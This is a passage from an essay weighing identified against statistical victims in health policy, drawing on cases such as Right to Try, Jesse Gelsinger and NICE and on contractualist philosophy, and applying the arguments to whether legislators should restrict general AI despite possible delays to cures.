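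Very few people appear to have used the U.S. Congress' *Right to Try Act*. The FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* lists 12 drugs for the period from May 2018 to the end of 2022, four for 2023 and five for 2024. That makes 21, or fewer if some drugs appear in more than one period. The law requires companies to tell the government how many patients they treated, but the FDA has not published the number. A year after the law passed, only two patients had publicly said they used it, according to RAPS's *Right to Try One Year Later*. President Trump says the law has saved thousands of lives, but FactCheck.org's *No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim* (2026) reports that the White House offered nothing to support this.

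The 2018 law made little difference because the FDA was not the main obstacle. Patients could already apply for unapproved drugs through the agency's expanded access program, and between 2019 and 2023 the FDA approved all but 158 of 17,964 requests for single patients. Drug companies refuse far more often, and neither the program nor the law requires them to provide a drug. Supporters and critics agree that the campaign for the law at least made more people aware of expanded access.

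Legislators could therefore side with the four patients while harming almost no one. Voting down a restriction on general AI for the sake of patients would have far greater consequences, and we can infer little from the success of Right to Try about whether they would do it.

### Stem cells and the children at the White House

In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal money for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. These cells can turn into any tissue in the body, and scientists obtain them by destroying embryos a few days old, usually ones left over from fertility treatment. Patients soon campaigned against the limit, including the actors Christopher Reeve, who had been paralyzed in a riding accident, and Michael J. Fox, who has Parkinson's disease. Nancy Reagan also spoke out while her husband was dying of Alzheimer's.

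Opponents of the research also had people to show. Some couples had donated spare embryos to others, and the resulting children became known as snowflakes. Hannah Strege, the first of them, was two when her parents brought her to a congressional hearing in 2001. Bush was surrounded by snowflake children when he vetoed a bill to relax the limit in July 2006. He said, "These boys and girls are not spare parts."

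The patients won in some places and lost in others. California voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research in 2004, and majorities in both houses of Congress voted for the bill that Bush vetoed. But the House could not override the veto, so the federal limit stayed until President Obama lifted it in 2009.

Neither side's famous people were the ones whose lives depended on the policy. The snowflake children had already been born, and no research grant could harm them. Reeve died in 2004, years before anyone tested a treatment made from embryonic stem cells on an injured spine, so he would almost certainly have died without one whatever Bush had done. Many researchers thought Alzheimer's a poor candidate for this kind of treatment. The first striking results came much later, in type 1 diabetes. In 2025, Trevor Reichman and colleagues reported that ten of twelve people with a severe form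 of the disease no longer needed insulin a year after a full dose of islet cells derived from stem cells.

The dispute shows that an advocate for unseen victims can find someone to stand in for them. This would be harder for supporters of a restriction on general AI, because there are no survivors of an AI catastrophe to invite to the White House. Everyone also agreed that the research would destroy embryos, and argued about whether that was wrong. The argument over AI is about how likely it is to kill billions of people, which everyone agrees would be wrong. Bush's limit also left private and state-funded research legal, which a ban on superintelligence would not do for AI.

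### Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger had a mild form of a rare liver disorder that stops the body from clearing ammonia, and he controlled it with diet and pills. In September 1999, at 18, he joined a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Doctors injected him with a modified cold virus carrying a working copy of the gene he lacked. The trial tested safety and was not expected to cure him. The researchers hoped it would lead to a treatment for babies with the severe form, many of whom die within weeks. Gelsinger died of a massive immune reaction four days after the injection.

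Investigators found that the researchers had broken the trial's rules, and that the consent form had not mentioned monkeys that died after a similar treatment. In January 2000, the FDA halted the university's gene therapy trials. Jesse's father, Paul, testified before a Senate subcommittee. Regulators tightened their supervision, and investors and researchers became warier of gene therapy. The United States did not approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until 2017.

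Gelsinger was one identified patient with a grieving father, and his death did much to slow research meant to help many thousands of patients. Regulators would have become cautious even if he had lived, because a few years later several children in France developed leukemia after gene therapy for an immune disorder. Some of the delay was useful. James Wilson, who had led the trial, turned to a different family of viruses, and one that his laboratory discovered now carries the gene in Zolgensma, a treatment for infants with spinal muscular atrophy.

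As with thalidomide, the person everyone saw, Gelsinger, was beyond help. His death influenced a choice between two sets of statistical victims, none of whom anyone could name. Stricter rules protected future volunteers but left future patients worse off.

The gene therapy case is the clearest evidence against the idea that vivid stories always favor speed. A single death traced to a general AI system might build more support for a restriction than repeated warnings about extinction. But gene therapy could fail in one patient, and researchers could then study what went wrong and try again. Supporters of a restriction fear that there would be no second attempt with general AI.

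### Health services and the rule of rescue

In his 1986 essay "Bentham in a Box", the bioethicist Albert Jonsen gave the name *rule of rescue* to the duty people feel to save an identifiable person in danger of death, whatever the cost. He compared heart surgeons and transplant teams to people who throw a rope to someone drowning, and thought the impulse to rescue had great moral significance. But he feared that it was becoming a compulsion, "more instinctive than rational", that would defeat any attempt to spend health budgets where they do the most good.

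In 1987, Oregon stopped paying for most organ and bone marrow transplants for people on Medicaid, the public insurance program for the poor, to spend the money on basic care for more people. Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukemia, died that December while his family was still trying to raise $100,000 for a transplant. Despite a national outcry, legislators refused to restore the funding and set out to ration care openly instead. A commission ranked treatments by how much each cost for the health it produced, so that the state could pay for everything above a cutoff.

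The first list, in 1990, was an embarrassment. In the best-known example, which Hammitt and Treich repeat, it ranked capping a damaged tooth above surgery for ectopic pregnancy, a condition that can kill the woman. This could happen if a $40 cap were worth a third of a year of healthy life and a $4,000 operation gave a woman 33 more healthy years. The cap would cost $120 for each healthy year and the operation $121, so the cap would rank first, although it would take about a hundred caps to do as much good as one operation. The commission abandoned the method and moved treatments that prevent death from acute illness to the top.

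This was a victory for only part of the rule of rescue, though people often describe it as a victory for the whole rule. The public wanted priority for people in mortal danger, whether or not they were identified. Coby Howard did not get priority even though he was identified, and nobody knew which women would have an ectopic pregnancy when the commission wrote its second list.

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service on which treatments are worth their price. In 2006 it asked its Citizens Council, a panel of ordinary people, about the rule of rescue, and 21 of the 27 members wanted some version of it for exceptional cases. NICE declined to adopt one. It wrote in its 2008 guidance that it had to consider present and future patients "who are anonymous" and may have nobody to argue for them. NICE replaced this guidance with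 a set of principles in 2020, but it still tells its committees to judge a treatment by its benefits to the population and its value for money. Since 2022, NICE has given extra weight to health gains for people with severe illnesses, whether or not those people are identified.

Politicians sometimes overruled NICE. After campaigns by cancer patients, the government set up a fund in 2011 to pay for cancer drugs that NICE had rejected or not yet assessed. Ajay Aggarwal and colleagues found in 2017 that only 18 of 47 drug uses the fund paid for had been shown to lengthen life, typically by about three months.

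An agency with a fixed budget and a published method can evidently resist pressure from visible patients better than a minister can. But NICE knows roughly what the health service could buy with the money it saves, from long experience with other treatments. A body overseeing general AI would lack that advantage, because nobody has comparable experience of how much a restriction on AI would improve safety.

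### What cost-benefit analysis does with a known victim

Governments also use *cost-benefit analysis*, which converts a policy's effects into money and adds them up. To value safety, economists ask what people would pay for a slightly smaller chance of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to remove a one-in-100,000 risk of death, they would together pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. This sum is called the *value of a statistical life*, and American agencies have used figures close to $13 million in recent years. It differs from what a person would pay to escape certain death, which for most people is everything they have.

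The method gives full weight to small risks shared by many people. A one in a million risk of death for each of 340 million Americans counts as 340 deaths, or about $4.4 billion. The five-year delay in the earlier example, with a 20 percent chance that AI would have brought the cure, counts as about 350 deaths, or $4.6 billion. The two totals are nearly equal, although the first risk threatens the whole country and the second mostly threatens people who get one disease. The method counts 340 deaths for the first risk even though the actual toll would almost certainly be either zero or 340 million.

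One might expect identified people to count for more once the risks are large. Hammitt and Treich show that there is no general rule. In a version of their model, Ann and Ben each have $100,000 and a 50 percent chance of surviving the year, and money is useful to them only if they survive. One project would raise their average chance of survival by 10 percentage points, and another would lower it by 10. Either they know nothing about who will be affected, or they know that the whole change, 20 points, will fall on Ann:

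| Project | Neither knows who is affected | Both know it is Ann |
|---|---|---|
| Safer: the most they would pay in total | $33,333 | $28,571 |
| More dangerous: the least they would accept in total | $50,000 | $66,667 |

If we know that Ann will be harmed, the harm counts for more, because someone facing a large risk demands a great deal of money to accept it. Help counts for less if we know she will receive it, because she would pay less than twice as much for twice the benefit. Each dollar becomes more valuable to her as her chance of living to spend it rises. A safety project that cost $30,000 would therefore pass the test if nobody knew whom it would help, but fail if everyone did. This reverses the rule of rescue.

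The result changes again if the people who would be helped were already in more danger. Suppose 50 people are going to die and a program would save 20 of them. If 1,000 people with $100,000 each share the risk equally, they would pay about $2.1 million in total. If they learn that all 50 deaths will be among a particular 60 people, those 60 would pay $4 million in total, because people who will probably die anyway have little reason to save their money. This case most resembles that of patients waiting for a cure, and here narrowing down the victims favors them. But Hammitt and Treich show that the effect can reverse if people dislike financial risk.

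All of these differences come from measuring in dollars. If we count deaths instead, the program saves 20 people whoever they are, and 20 points for Ann are worth the same as 10 each for Ann and Ben. Caring about other people doesn't justify favoring identified victims either, at least if we care about everything that matters to them, because we then have to count what a project costs them as well as its effect on their safety.

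Hammitt and Treich therefore look to politics to explain why governments favor identified people. Besides blame, they mention officials' empathy, politicians who exploit voters' emotions, and the fact that small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than a large public whose members each have little to gain. This last explanation fits AIDS patients well, but it doesn't fit diet soda drinkers, who also won.

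Like Jenni and Loewenstein, they warn that people who know who stands to gain or lose can release that information when it suits them. A government that could learn which workers a project would kill might even prefer not to find out.

For general AI, the dollar figures are least reliable for the large risks that matter most. The value of a statistical life comes from small changes in risk. A patient's 6 percent chance of dying because of a restriction is not small, and neither is the risk of extinction if the people most worried about it are right. The figure also reflects what Broughel, in *Rethinking the Value of Life*, calls the willingness to pay of "current citizens", so people not yet born count only as far as someone alive today would pay to protect them.

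## Is there a moral reason to favour identified people?

Fear of blame can explain why an official protects an identified person, but it does not justify the choice. *Identified Versus Statistical Lives* (Cohen, Daniels and Eyal, 2015) collects philosophers' arguments for and against giving identified people priority. Michael Slote, Norman Daniels and Caspar Hare each defend some priority, though Daniels and Hare do not claim that it justifies letting a larger number die. Dan Brock, Matthew Adler, Michael Otsuka and Nir Eyal reject the priority.

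Much of the debate is about a trapped miner. Stefánsson's *Identified Person “Bias” as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances* uses a version in which the miner will die unless rescuers dig him out. The rescue would use up the mine's safety budget, which could instead cut the risk of death for each of 100 other miners by almost one percentage point. Either way, we can expect to save about one life. Many people would dig, and several reasons might support that choice. Not all of those reasons apply to patients waiting for a cure, because the rescuers know where the miner is and how to get him out.

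### Compassion

Slote holds that an act is wrong if it shows a lack of fully developed empathy. Empathy responds more strongly to a person in front of us than to someone we know only from a description. On this view, a manager who leaves a trapped miner to die and buys safety equipment instead is less compassionate than one who digs for him, even if the equipment would save more lives.

Empathy is a problematic basis for favouring identified people because it depends on who happens to come to our attention. Chappell (2019), in *Overriding Virtue*, points out that people may also feel more empathy for members of their own race, which would not mean that other races deserve less help. Slote once accepted that future psychology might reveal awkward facts of this kind, but he has since told Chappell that he no longer thinks his theory depends on them. Chappell replies to the earlier position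 that if another moral theory would correctly condemn racist empathy, we can use that theory to judge the empathy we actually have. He also argues that a selfish person who did not know whether they were the trapped miner or one of the future miners would choose the equipment if it saved more lives, because it would give them a better chance of survival.

Slote's view also has a factual problem, because the large replications found that describing a victim hardly changes how much people help. Slote could say that fully developed empathy differs from what online survey-takers feel, but then he would have to show that such empathy favors identified people. Bertrand Russell, whom Chappell quotes, thought that statistics could stir the most developed sympathy.

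Chappell thinks we should still feel for the miner. It would be odd to feel torn between two £20 notes, because either will do. People are not interchangeable in this way, so someone who rightly leaves one person to die to save several should still regret it. A supporter of a restriction on general AI therefore has reason to be uncomfortable about the patients, but this discomfort is not a sign that the restriction is wrong. Opponents should feel the same about the people who might die in a catastrophe, though this probably comes less easily.

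Even if Slote is right about the miner, his argument gives less reason to favour patients than it seems to. In his view, we feel more for people whose trouble is "contemporaneous and definite" than for those whose trouble is uncertain or still to come. A patient's illness is contemporaneous and definite, but a cure that general AI might find in three years is neither. In the earlier example, the five-year delay kills 1,730 people, about 1,440 of whom are not yet ill. Compassion for today's patients is a better argument for pain relief and access to existing drugs than against restricting general AI.

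A doctor may have a special duty to her own patients, and Chappell's impartial view of helping strangers allows for such duties. She can advocate for them as strongly as she likes. But a senator has constituents among both the identified patients and the statistical catastrophe victims, so a duty to constituents is not a reason to favour the patients.

### Urgency and need

Patients are ill now, and some of them can't wait. That urgency is a reason to help them, but it doesn't depend on their being identified. If a hurricane will hit a city tonight, getting people out is urgent even though nobody knows whom the storm would kill. And a patient whose disease will take thirty years to progress is identified, but isn't an urgent case.

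Emergency rooms treat a bleeding patient before one with a broken wrist because the wrist can wait. Urgency is mainly a reason to help people in a certain order, and it works well as long as everyone is eventually helped. It is much less persuasive when helping the first person means others will never get help. If the mine buys no safety equipment, another miner may later be trapped, and his need will then be just as urgent. Stefánsson, who wants to defend the rescue, concedes that some of the support for it may come from a bias toward the present. He says a risk of death is just as bad if it comes a little later.

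There is still some reason to help people in present need first. People who will fall ill in five years have five more years in which someone might find another way to help them, while a patient with six months to live does not. The urgency of preventing a catastrophe also depends on whether there will be later chances to act. Congress could wait without giving up any protection if it could pass an equally effective restriction in two years. But if a company is going to build the dangerous system next spring, protecting people from it is as urgent as treating any patient, even though the deaths might come later.

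A general AI cure also does not exist yet, so nobody is withholding it from patients. A patient with six months to live will die before year 3 whatever Congress does, so the vote matters least to the patients closest to death.

Need is arguably a separate reason to give patients extra weight, since many are in pain and have already lost years of health. But a weight for severe illness, like NICE's, applies equally to people who have not yet fallen ill.

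### Fairness and concentrated risk

In *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims* (2012), Daniels writes that he had thought preferring an identified victim could have no moral force, but the arguments on both sides convinced him that reasonable people can disagree. He was impressed by the fairness argument that the trapped miner is much worse off than the others at the moment of choice, because he is sure to die without help while each of them will probably be fine. In his 2015 chapter, Daniels concluded that concentrated risk might break a tie but could not do more, so the mine should buy the equipment if it would save slightly more lives in expectation.

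Stefánsson thinks concentration can do more than break ties. Just as a first pair of shoes is worth more to you than a fourth, he thinks an extra chance of survival is worth more, morally, when it goes to someone with little chance than to someone with a high one. He illustrates this by valuing a chance of survival at its square root. If the equipment raises the chance of survival for each of the 100 other miners from 80 to 81 percent, it adds √0.81 − √0.80, or about 0.0056, per miner and 0.56 in total. Rescuing the trapped miner raises his chance from 0 to 1 and so adds 1. The mine should therefore rescue him, even if the equipment would save slightly more people on average. But if the equipment would cut the risk by ten percentage points for each of ten million miners, it would add more than 500,000 times as much as the rescue, and the mine should buy it.

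We can apply the same formula to the patients. We again assume a 20 percent chance that general AI would bring a cure in year 3, with a cure otherwise coming in year 8, and leave aside any catastrophe that might kill the patients. A patient who is ill today then has a 12.1 percent chance of being cured without a restriction and a 6.3 percent chance with one. The patient's loss from the restriction is √0.121 − √0.063, or about 0.097. If a healthy person's chance of living to year 8 fell by the same 5.8 points, from 95 percent to about 89, the loss would be about 0.030. The patient's loss counts for roughly three times as much, so four healthy people facing an equal drop would outweigh one patient. The square root is only an illustration, and a different curve would give a different ratio.

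Only people whose chances are poor now have this advantage. The 1,440 people in the example who have not yet fallen ill don't have it, because their chances are as good as anyone's. Stefánsson means objective chances, like those of a fair coin, so the advantage doesn't depend on what anyone knows. He says that a person can count as identified in his sense even if nobody has worked out who they are. So he has given a reason to favor people at concentrated risk, which is not quite a reason to favor identified people.

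Eyal doubts that concentration of risk matters in itself. In a case from his chapter, which Stefánsson quotes, you run the power station of a British city during the Blitz. Someone has left a streetlamp on, and German pilots will use it to aim at the house next to it. Turning it off would be expensive and would only move the danger, because the city is so crowded that the bomb would hit some other house. Stefánsson replies that you have a moral reason to turn it off, since everyone would then face the same risk, but he admits that some readers will find this hard to accept.

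Anyone who finds Eyal's case convincing should be careful about applying it to AI. A restriction that merely swapped one group of victims for another of the same size would be like turning off the lamp. But neither side describes the choice that way. Supporters think a restriction would prevent far more deaths than it causes, and opponents think the reverse.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a chance is worth anything if nothing comes of it. Hare argues that a person who dies is not significantly better off for having had a high chance of living. Stefánsson thinks the chance can still be good for that person. If Hare is right, chances of living are not a separate good to be shared out fairly in addition to lives themselves.

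Żuradzki adds an awkward case in which spreading chances favors unidentified people. Anthony and four other men will all die unless you act. You can save Anthony, or you can save one of the other four, without knowing which. If you choose Anthony, he is certain to survive, while the other choice gives each of the four a one-in-four chance. A rule in favor of spreading chances therefore requires you to let Anthony die, although he is the only identified person you could save.

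This becomes much more extreme under Stefánsson's formula. Suppose you can save one doomed person almost for certain, or give each of a million doomed people a one-in-a-million chance. The second choice also saves one person on average, with about a 37 percent chance of saving nobody. But because the square root of a millionth is a thousandth, the formula makes the second choice a thousand times as valuable. Stefánsson accepts that his view favors the million and that some people will find this counterintuitive.

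This is probably the argument in the literature that most favours patients, since general AI is supposed to offer slim hopes to people who have no other hope. But it gives the same support to any slim hope, such as a long-shot cancer trial or a neglected antibiotic. If we don't believe its result in the case of the million, we shouldn't rely on it here.

### When nobody would have been the one saved

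A doctor has one dose of a drug and four dying patients. She plans to choose among them with a device whose result is undetermined until she presses the button. Instead she throws the dose away, and all four die. Each family can complain that their relative lost a one-in-four chance of getting the drug. But none of them can truthfully say that their relative would have lived, because she never pressed the button, so there is no fact about whom the device would have chosen.

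*Obligations to Merely Statistical People* (Hare, 2012) begins with wrongs done to somebody. If I ignore your SOS, I wrong you in particular. With the discarded dose, it is hard to find anyone the doctor owed a rescue, because no one in particular would have been rescued.

This can decide which of two rescues you should choose. In the case of Alice and her four friends, one rescue saves Alice, and the other saves whichever of the four would have died. Suppose there is no fact about which of them that is. The first rescue does something very good for Alice. The second raises each friend's chance of survival from 75 percent to 100, which is quite good for each of them but not, in Hare's view, very good for any one person. Someone dies either way, and Żuradzki reports Hare's rule that, other things being equal, we should concentrate good effects on one person, so you should save Alice.

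But the doctor obviously did something terrible, whether or not we can say to whom. Otsuka argues in *Risking Life and Limb* that we should discount a complaint by the chance that someone will suffer the harm, rather than by any particular person's chance of suffering it. In the doctor's case, it was certain that someone would have lived. Otsuka thinks the case for preventing the greater harm hardly weakens when there is no fact about who the victim would be.

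Żuradzki finds it arbitrary that so much should depend on how a danger works. If a hidden gene had determined which of Alice's friends would die, the second rescue would have been very good for that particular woman, and Hare's reason for preferring Alice would disappear, even though you would know no more about the friends than before. The dispute matters little in practice anyway, because Hare says that we have a stronger obligation to help two merely statistical people than one identified person.

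Applied to AI, Hare's reasoning has the surprising result that it is easier to say who was wronged by a catastrophe than who was wronged by the delay a restriction causes. Suppose a restriction passes and a woman dies of her disease in year 5. Whether general AI would have produced a cure by then may depend on experiments that nobody ran, so there may be no fact about whether she would have lived. She is in the same position as the doctor's patients. Now suppose that Congress rejects the restriction and AI kills everyone. If the restriction would have prevented this, each victim would have lived longer had Congress passed it.

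Supporters of a restriction shouldn't put much weight on this. It arises with technologies in general, because we see what they do if we build them and can only guess what they would have done if we don't. Otsuka's objection is also as good a defense of the woman as of the doctor's patients.

### Deciding as if we knew the names

Brock and Wikler wrote that the statistical lives we save are "just as real as identified lives". In his 2015 chapter, Brock argued that if all human lives have equal worth, anyone who would rather save an identified person needs a reason compatible with that. Stefánsson thinks his own view passes this test because, under it, raising someone's chance of survival from 10 to 20 percent has the same value whoever they are. Slote's view may not pass, since some people arouse nobody's empathy.

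Żuradzki argues that knowing who someone is does not matter in itself. An official who learns a stranger's surname, ID number or genotype has learned nothing that could make that person more deserving than another stranger. Żuradzki examines three defences of favouring identified people and rejects them all. But he concedes that equal treatment is hard to achieve, partly because many people treat unidentified individuals like characters in fiction.

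Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) make a more general argument in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* They describe two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, who are about to go blind. A stranger called Teresa can give both of them one of two medicines. The first leaves each boy with considerably impaired sight, worth 0.8 on a scale where full sight is worth 1. The second gives one boy full sight and leaves the other severely impaired, at 0.65, and each boy has a 50 percent chance of being the one with full sight. The second medicine is worth 0.825 to each boy on average, so a guardian who cared only about Adam would choose it, and so would a guardian who cared only about Bill.

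Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say that Teresa should choose the first option. If she knew Bill would be the unlucky boy, she would give up some of Adam's sight to spare him, because she rightly gives extra weight to the worse off. If she knew it would be Adam, she would give up some of Bill's sight to spare Adam. She knows it will be one of them. Their *principle of full information* says that if you would rightly rank two options the same way whatever the missing facts turned out to be, you should rank them that way now.

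They see a similar conflict in a 2009 decision by a United States task force, which recommended against routine mammograms for women aged 40 to 49 because the expected harms of screening slightly outweighed the expected benefits for each woman. But without routine screening, some of these women would die early of cancers that screening would have found.

The principle is a strong argument against favouring identified people. Suppose the mine's safety equipment would certainly save two of the 100 miners, and you would save two miners rather than one if you knew all the names. You would choose the equipment whichever two miners you learned it would save, so you should choose it without knowing who they are.

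Hare disagrees with the principle, arguing in *Should We Wish Well to All?* that it is fine to do what is best for one person in expectation, and that dealing with a group may just amount to dealing with many individuals at once. If Teresa were treating only Adam, she could give him the gamble for his own sake, and the same goes for Bill. It is strange that she could give the gamble to either boy alone but would have to refuse it when treating both. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve would answer that she then knows one of the boys would be better off with the other medicine, even though she doesn't know which.

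The disagreement matters less for general AI than one might expect. Imagine that before the vote, Congress received a list of everyone who would die because of each choice. For the disease in the earlier example, and a catastrophe that kills everyone in year 10, the lists would depend on what general AI would do:

| If built, general AI would bring | Deaths caused by allowing it | Deaths caused by the restriction |
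|---|---|---|
| An early cure and no catastrophe | None | About 1,730 |
| A catastrophe and no early cure | Everyone alive in year 10 | None |
| An early cure, then a catastrophe | Everyone alive in year 10 | About 1,730, most of whom would otherwise have died in year 10 |
| Neither | None | None |

The principle doesn't settle how Congress should vote. Almost anyone would reject the restriction in the first row and pass it in the second and third, so the best choice depends on the missing facts. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say that their argument has no force in such cases. They also exclude cases in which everyone's fate is perfectly correlated, as it would be in an extinction.

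It does show how little of the preference for patients comes from their being identified. Everybody on either list would be identified, and the patients would be on both, since a catastrophe would kill them too. Someone who still wanted to favor the people on the restriction's list could point out that many of them are seriously ill or have little time left. But those reasons are about need and urgency, and would not justify favoring the healthy people on the same list. Most of the argument would be about which row of the table is true.

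### Harming and failing to help

Opponents of a restriction may object that it would harm patients, while a legislator who votes against it merely fails to protect people from a danger that others create. Most people think it is worse to harm someone than to fail to help them. For example, it is wrong to take a stranger's kidney, even though you may refuse to give her one of yours.

The accusation has some merit. A government that forbids a company to make a drug does more than decline to pay for it. If an armed man keeps a surgeon out of the operating room and the patient dies of disease, we still blame the man. The Abigail Alliance made this kind of complaint when it said the FDA was keeping dying patients from drugs that companies might have sold them.

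A restriction on general AI is less direct than an armed man stopping a surgeon from saving a patient. The armed man knows whom the surgeon was about to save and that she could have done it. A legislator would be stopping companies from building a system that might one day help scientists find a drug, and the patient who needs that drug never had a claim on it. Still, if the cure would have come without the restriction, this patient loses just as much as the surgeon's patient.

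Supporters of a restriction can direct the same accusation at companies that build general AI, which they say impose a risk of death on billions of people who never agreed to it. They can compare a law stopping these companies to a law that stops a factory from dumping poison in a river, which is not an attack on the people who would have bought the factory's products. On this view, the government would be preventing harm, even if patients lost something as a result.

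Both descriptions can be true at once, because they are about different people's actions. A legislator who votes for a restriction blocks a possible rescue, while one who votes against it allows someone else to endanger the public. Because governments are responsible for regulating dangerous activities, a legislator can't assume that voting no is safer just because someone else would create the danger. Similarly, a minister who let a company store explosives beside a school would not be excused because the company had put them there.

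Suppose the police block an ambulance because the driver wants to cross a crowded square at full speed, and the patient inside dies. The police prevented the rescue, but they were entitled to, because the driver had no right to save one person by running over others. If the square was empty, the police had no excuse for blocking the ambulance. If there was a small chance that someone would step in front of it, they should probably have let it through, since we allow ambulances to impose small risks on everyone.

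So the distinction between harming and failing to help doesn't settle the dispute. Whether stopping the companies wrongs patients depends largely on how dangerous general AI is and how likely it is to save them, and the two sides disagree about both. None of this depends on whether anyone can identify the victims. The police would have the same reason to stop the ambulance if they didn't know whom it would hit.

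## Could a restriction be justified to each person it affects?

If there were people in the square, the police could explain to the dead patient's family why they stopped the ambulance. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon built a theory of right and wrong around explanations of this kind. According to his *contractualism*, an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. A senator who accepted the theory would ask whether Congress could justify a restriction to a patient who may die because of it, and whether it could justify the lack of a restriction to everybody else.

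### One complaint at a time

Endörfer (2025) describes two limits on reasonable rejection in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*. You may object to a rule only because of what it does to you, not because of its effects on a group or the world. And you can't reasonably reject a rule if every alternative would burden somebody else much more. So for each option, we find the strongest *complaint* any one person could make against it, and we choose the option whose strongest complaint is weakest.

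*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) retells an example of Scanlon's in which Jones is getting painful electric shocks in the transmitter room of a television station. To free him, the station would have to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, which would upset millions of viewers. If we added up their disappointment, it would outweigh Jones's pain given enough viewers. Scanlon instead compares Jones's complaint with each viewer's separately. No viewer's complaint is anywhere near as strong, so the station should interrupt the match however many people are watching.

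Different people's complaints should not be added together because nobody experiences the total. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) quotes C. S. Lewis on two people who sit side by side with equally bad toothaches. Neither of them feels twice as much pain, even if you can say that the room contains twice as much. Scanlon does count numbers when the strongest complaints on both sides are equal, so he would save two people from death rather than one.

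This sounds promising for patients, who are few and have a lot at stake. Contractualism also suits policies that burden some people to protect others. John and Curran (2021), in *Costa, cancer and coronavirus*, use it as a guide to the ethics of lockdowns.

### Two vaccines for a million children

We can compare complaints easily enough if we know what will happen to everyone. Contractualists disagree about what to do when we don't, and much of their argument is about a case from Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015). A virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. Vaccine 1 will save them all but leave each with one paralyzed leg. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 percent chance of dying. The children's chances are independent, so we expect about 1,000 deaths.

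One approach is to judge each child's complaint *ex ante*, by that child's chances before anyone knows the outcome. Rüger works this out for a girl called Ann, setting full health at 10, life with a paralyzed leg at 8 and death at 0. Vaccine 1 is then worth 8 to her and vaccine 2 is worth 9.99. Someone who cared only about Ann would choose vaccine 2, and the same is true for every other child. Frick therefore thinks we should choose it for all of them. We could tell each child that "we did what was in your own best interest."

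The alternative is to judge complaints *ex post*, by the harm that results. With a million children, vaccine 2 will almost certainly fail to prevent at least one death. The child who dies loses a life, while no child given vaccine 1 loses more than the use of a leg, so on this view we should choose vaccine 1. Many people find this hard to accept. Scanlon reasoned ex post in his 1998 book, but has since changed his position and credits Frick.

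### Why Frick's version favors identified people

Suppose vaccine 3 protects 999,000 children completely but is useless for 1,000 known children with an unusual gene. It leads to as many deaths as vaccine 2. But each of the 1,000 is certain to die, so each has a full-strength complaint, and on the ex ante view vaccine 3 is the worst of the three.

Frick makes the same argument about the trapped miner. In the version in Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (2019), the miner is called Gareth, and spending the money on safety instead of his rescue would cut each of the 100 other miners' risk of death from 3 percent to 1 percent, saving two lives on average. Without rescue, Gareth faces certain death, while rescuing him would deny each of the others only a two-percentage-point reduction in risk. On this argument, nobody may add the hundred small complaints together, so the mine should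 rescue Gareth.

Frick thinks that an ex post contractualist would have to leave Gareth to die, because two deaths are worse than one. Rüger replies that two is only the average number of deaths. There is about a 60 percent chance that at least two miners would die, and an ex post contractualist may take account of the 40 percent chance that fewer would.

The ex ante view favors anyone whose chances are bad given what we know, and an identified victim is the extreme case. Frick judges chances by the information we have. If a test for the unusual gene existed but cost far too much, he would allow us to vaccinate without testing, as if every child ran the same small risk.

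Frick also limits the view himself. With 1,000 other miners instead of 100, the safety work would save 20 lives on average, and with a million it would save 20,000. Gareth would still have the strongest complaint, but Frick concedes that ex ante contractualism "goes too far" if it requires letting so many people die for Gareth's sake. At some point, he says, the much greater loss of life should decide what we do. He would not claim that one patient outweighs any number of people at risk from AI.

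Rüger finds this too convenient, because a defender of the ex post view could use the same remedy for that view's bad results, and a theory gives little guidance if we can overrule it whenever we dislike its results. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, is more forgiving. He thinks ex ante contractualism may be unable to provide a complete ethics of risk but identifies considerations that any such ethics needs.

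### A patient with two years left

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that general AI will kill everyone immediately, and a restriction would cut this to 5 percent. A patient has two years to live. Without the restriction, the patient has a chance *q* of both surviving general AI and getting a cure that adds 20 years. With the restriction, no cure will come in time.

Without the restriction, the patient can expect 0.9 × 2 + 20*q*, or 1.8 + 20*q*, years of life. With it, the patient can expect 0.95 × 2, or 1.9, years. The restriction therefore reduces the patient's expected life by 20*q* − 0.1 years. A healthy person who would otherwise live another 50 years can expect 45 years without the restriction and 47.5 with it, a gain of 2.5.

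On the ex ante view, the patient has the stronger complaint if 20*q* − 0.1 is more than 2.5, that is, if *q* is above 13 percent. If *q* is below 0.5 percent, the restriction is good for the patient too, because being slightly safer for two years is worth more than so small a chance.

Thirteen percent is a high value for *q*. In the earlier example, each of today's patients had a 29 percent chance of dying because of the delay, if the cure was otherwise certain to come in year 3. *q* would reach 13 percent only if general AI had about an even chance of delivering that cure on time (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.29 = 0.13). If its chance is 20 percent, as assumed before, *q* is about 5 percent, and the restriction shortens the patient's expected life by roughly one year.

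But contractualists have to compare the strongest complaints, and a 50-year-old's or a 30-year-old's may not be the strongest on either side. The threshold moves a good deal with the people we pick and with how much the restriction achieves:

| Patient | Healthy person | Cut in extinction risk | Patient's complaint is stronger if *q* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years left, cure adds 20 | 50 years left | 10% to 5% | 13% |
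| 2 years left, cure adds 20 | Child with 80 years left | 10% to 5% | 20.5% |
| Child with 2 years left, cure adds 70 | Child with 80 years left | 10% to 5% | 5.9% |
| 2 years left, cure adds 20 | 50 years left | 10% to 9% | 2.6% |

So patients have the strongest case against a restriction when the patient is a sick child and the restriction does little to reduce the risk. The number of people on each side makes no difference. If one adult patient had a *q* of 20 percent and everybody else was a healthy adult with 50 years left, that patient's complaint would be enough to block a restriction that would save, on average, 400 million of the world's 8 billion people. This is the case of Gareth and the million miners on a larger scale, and Frick would presumably say again that the loss of life should be decisive.

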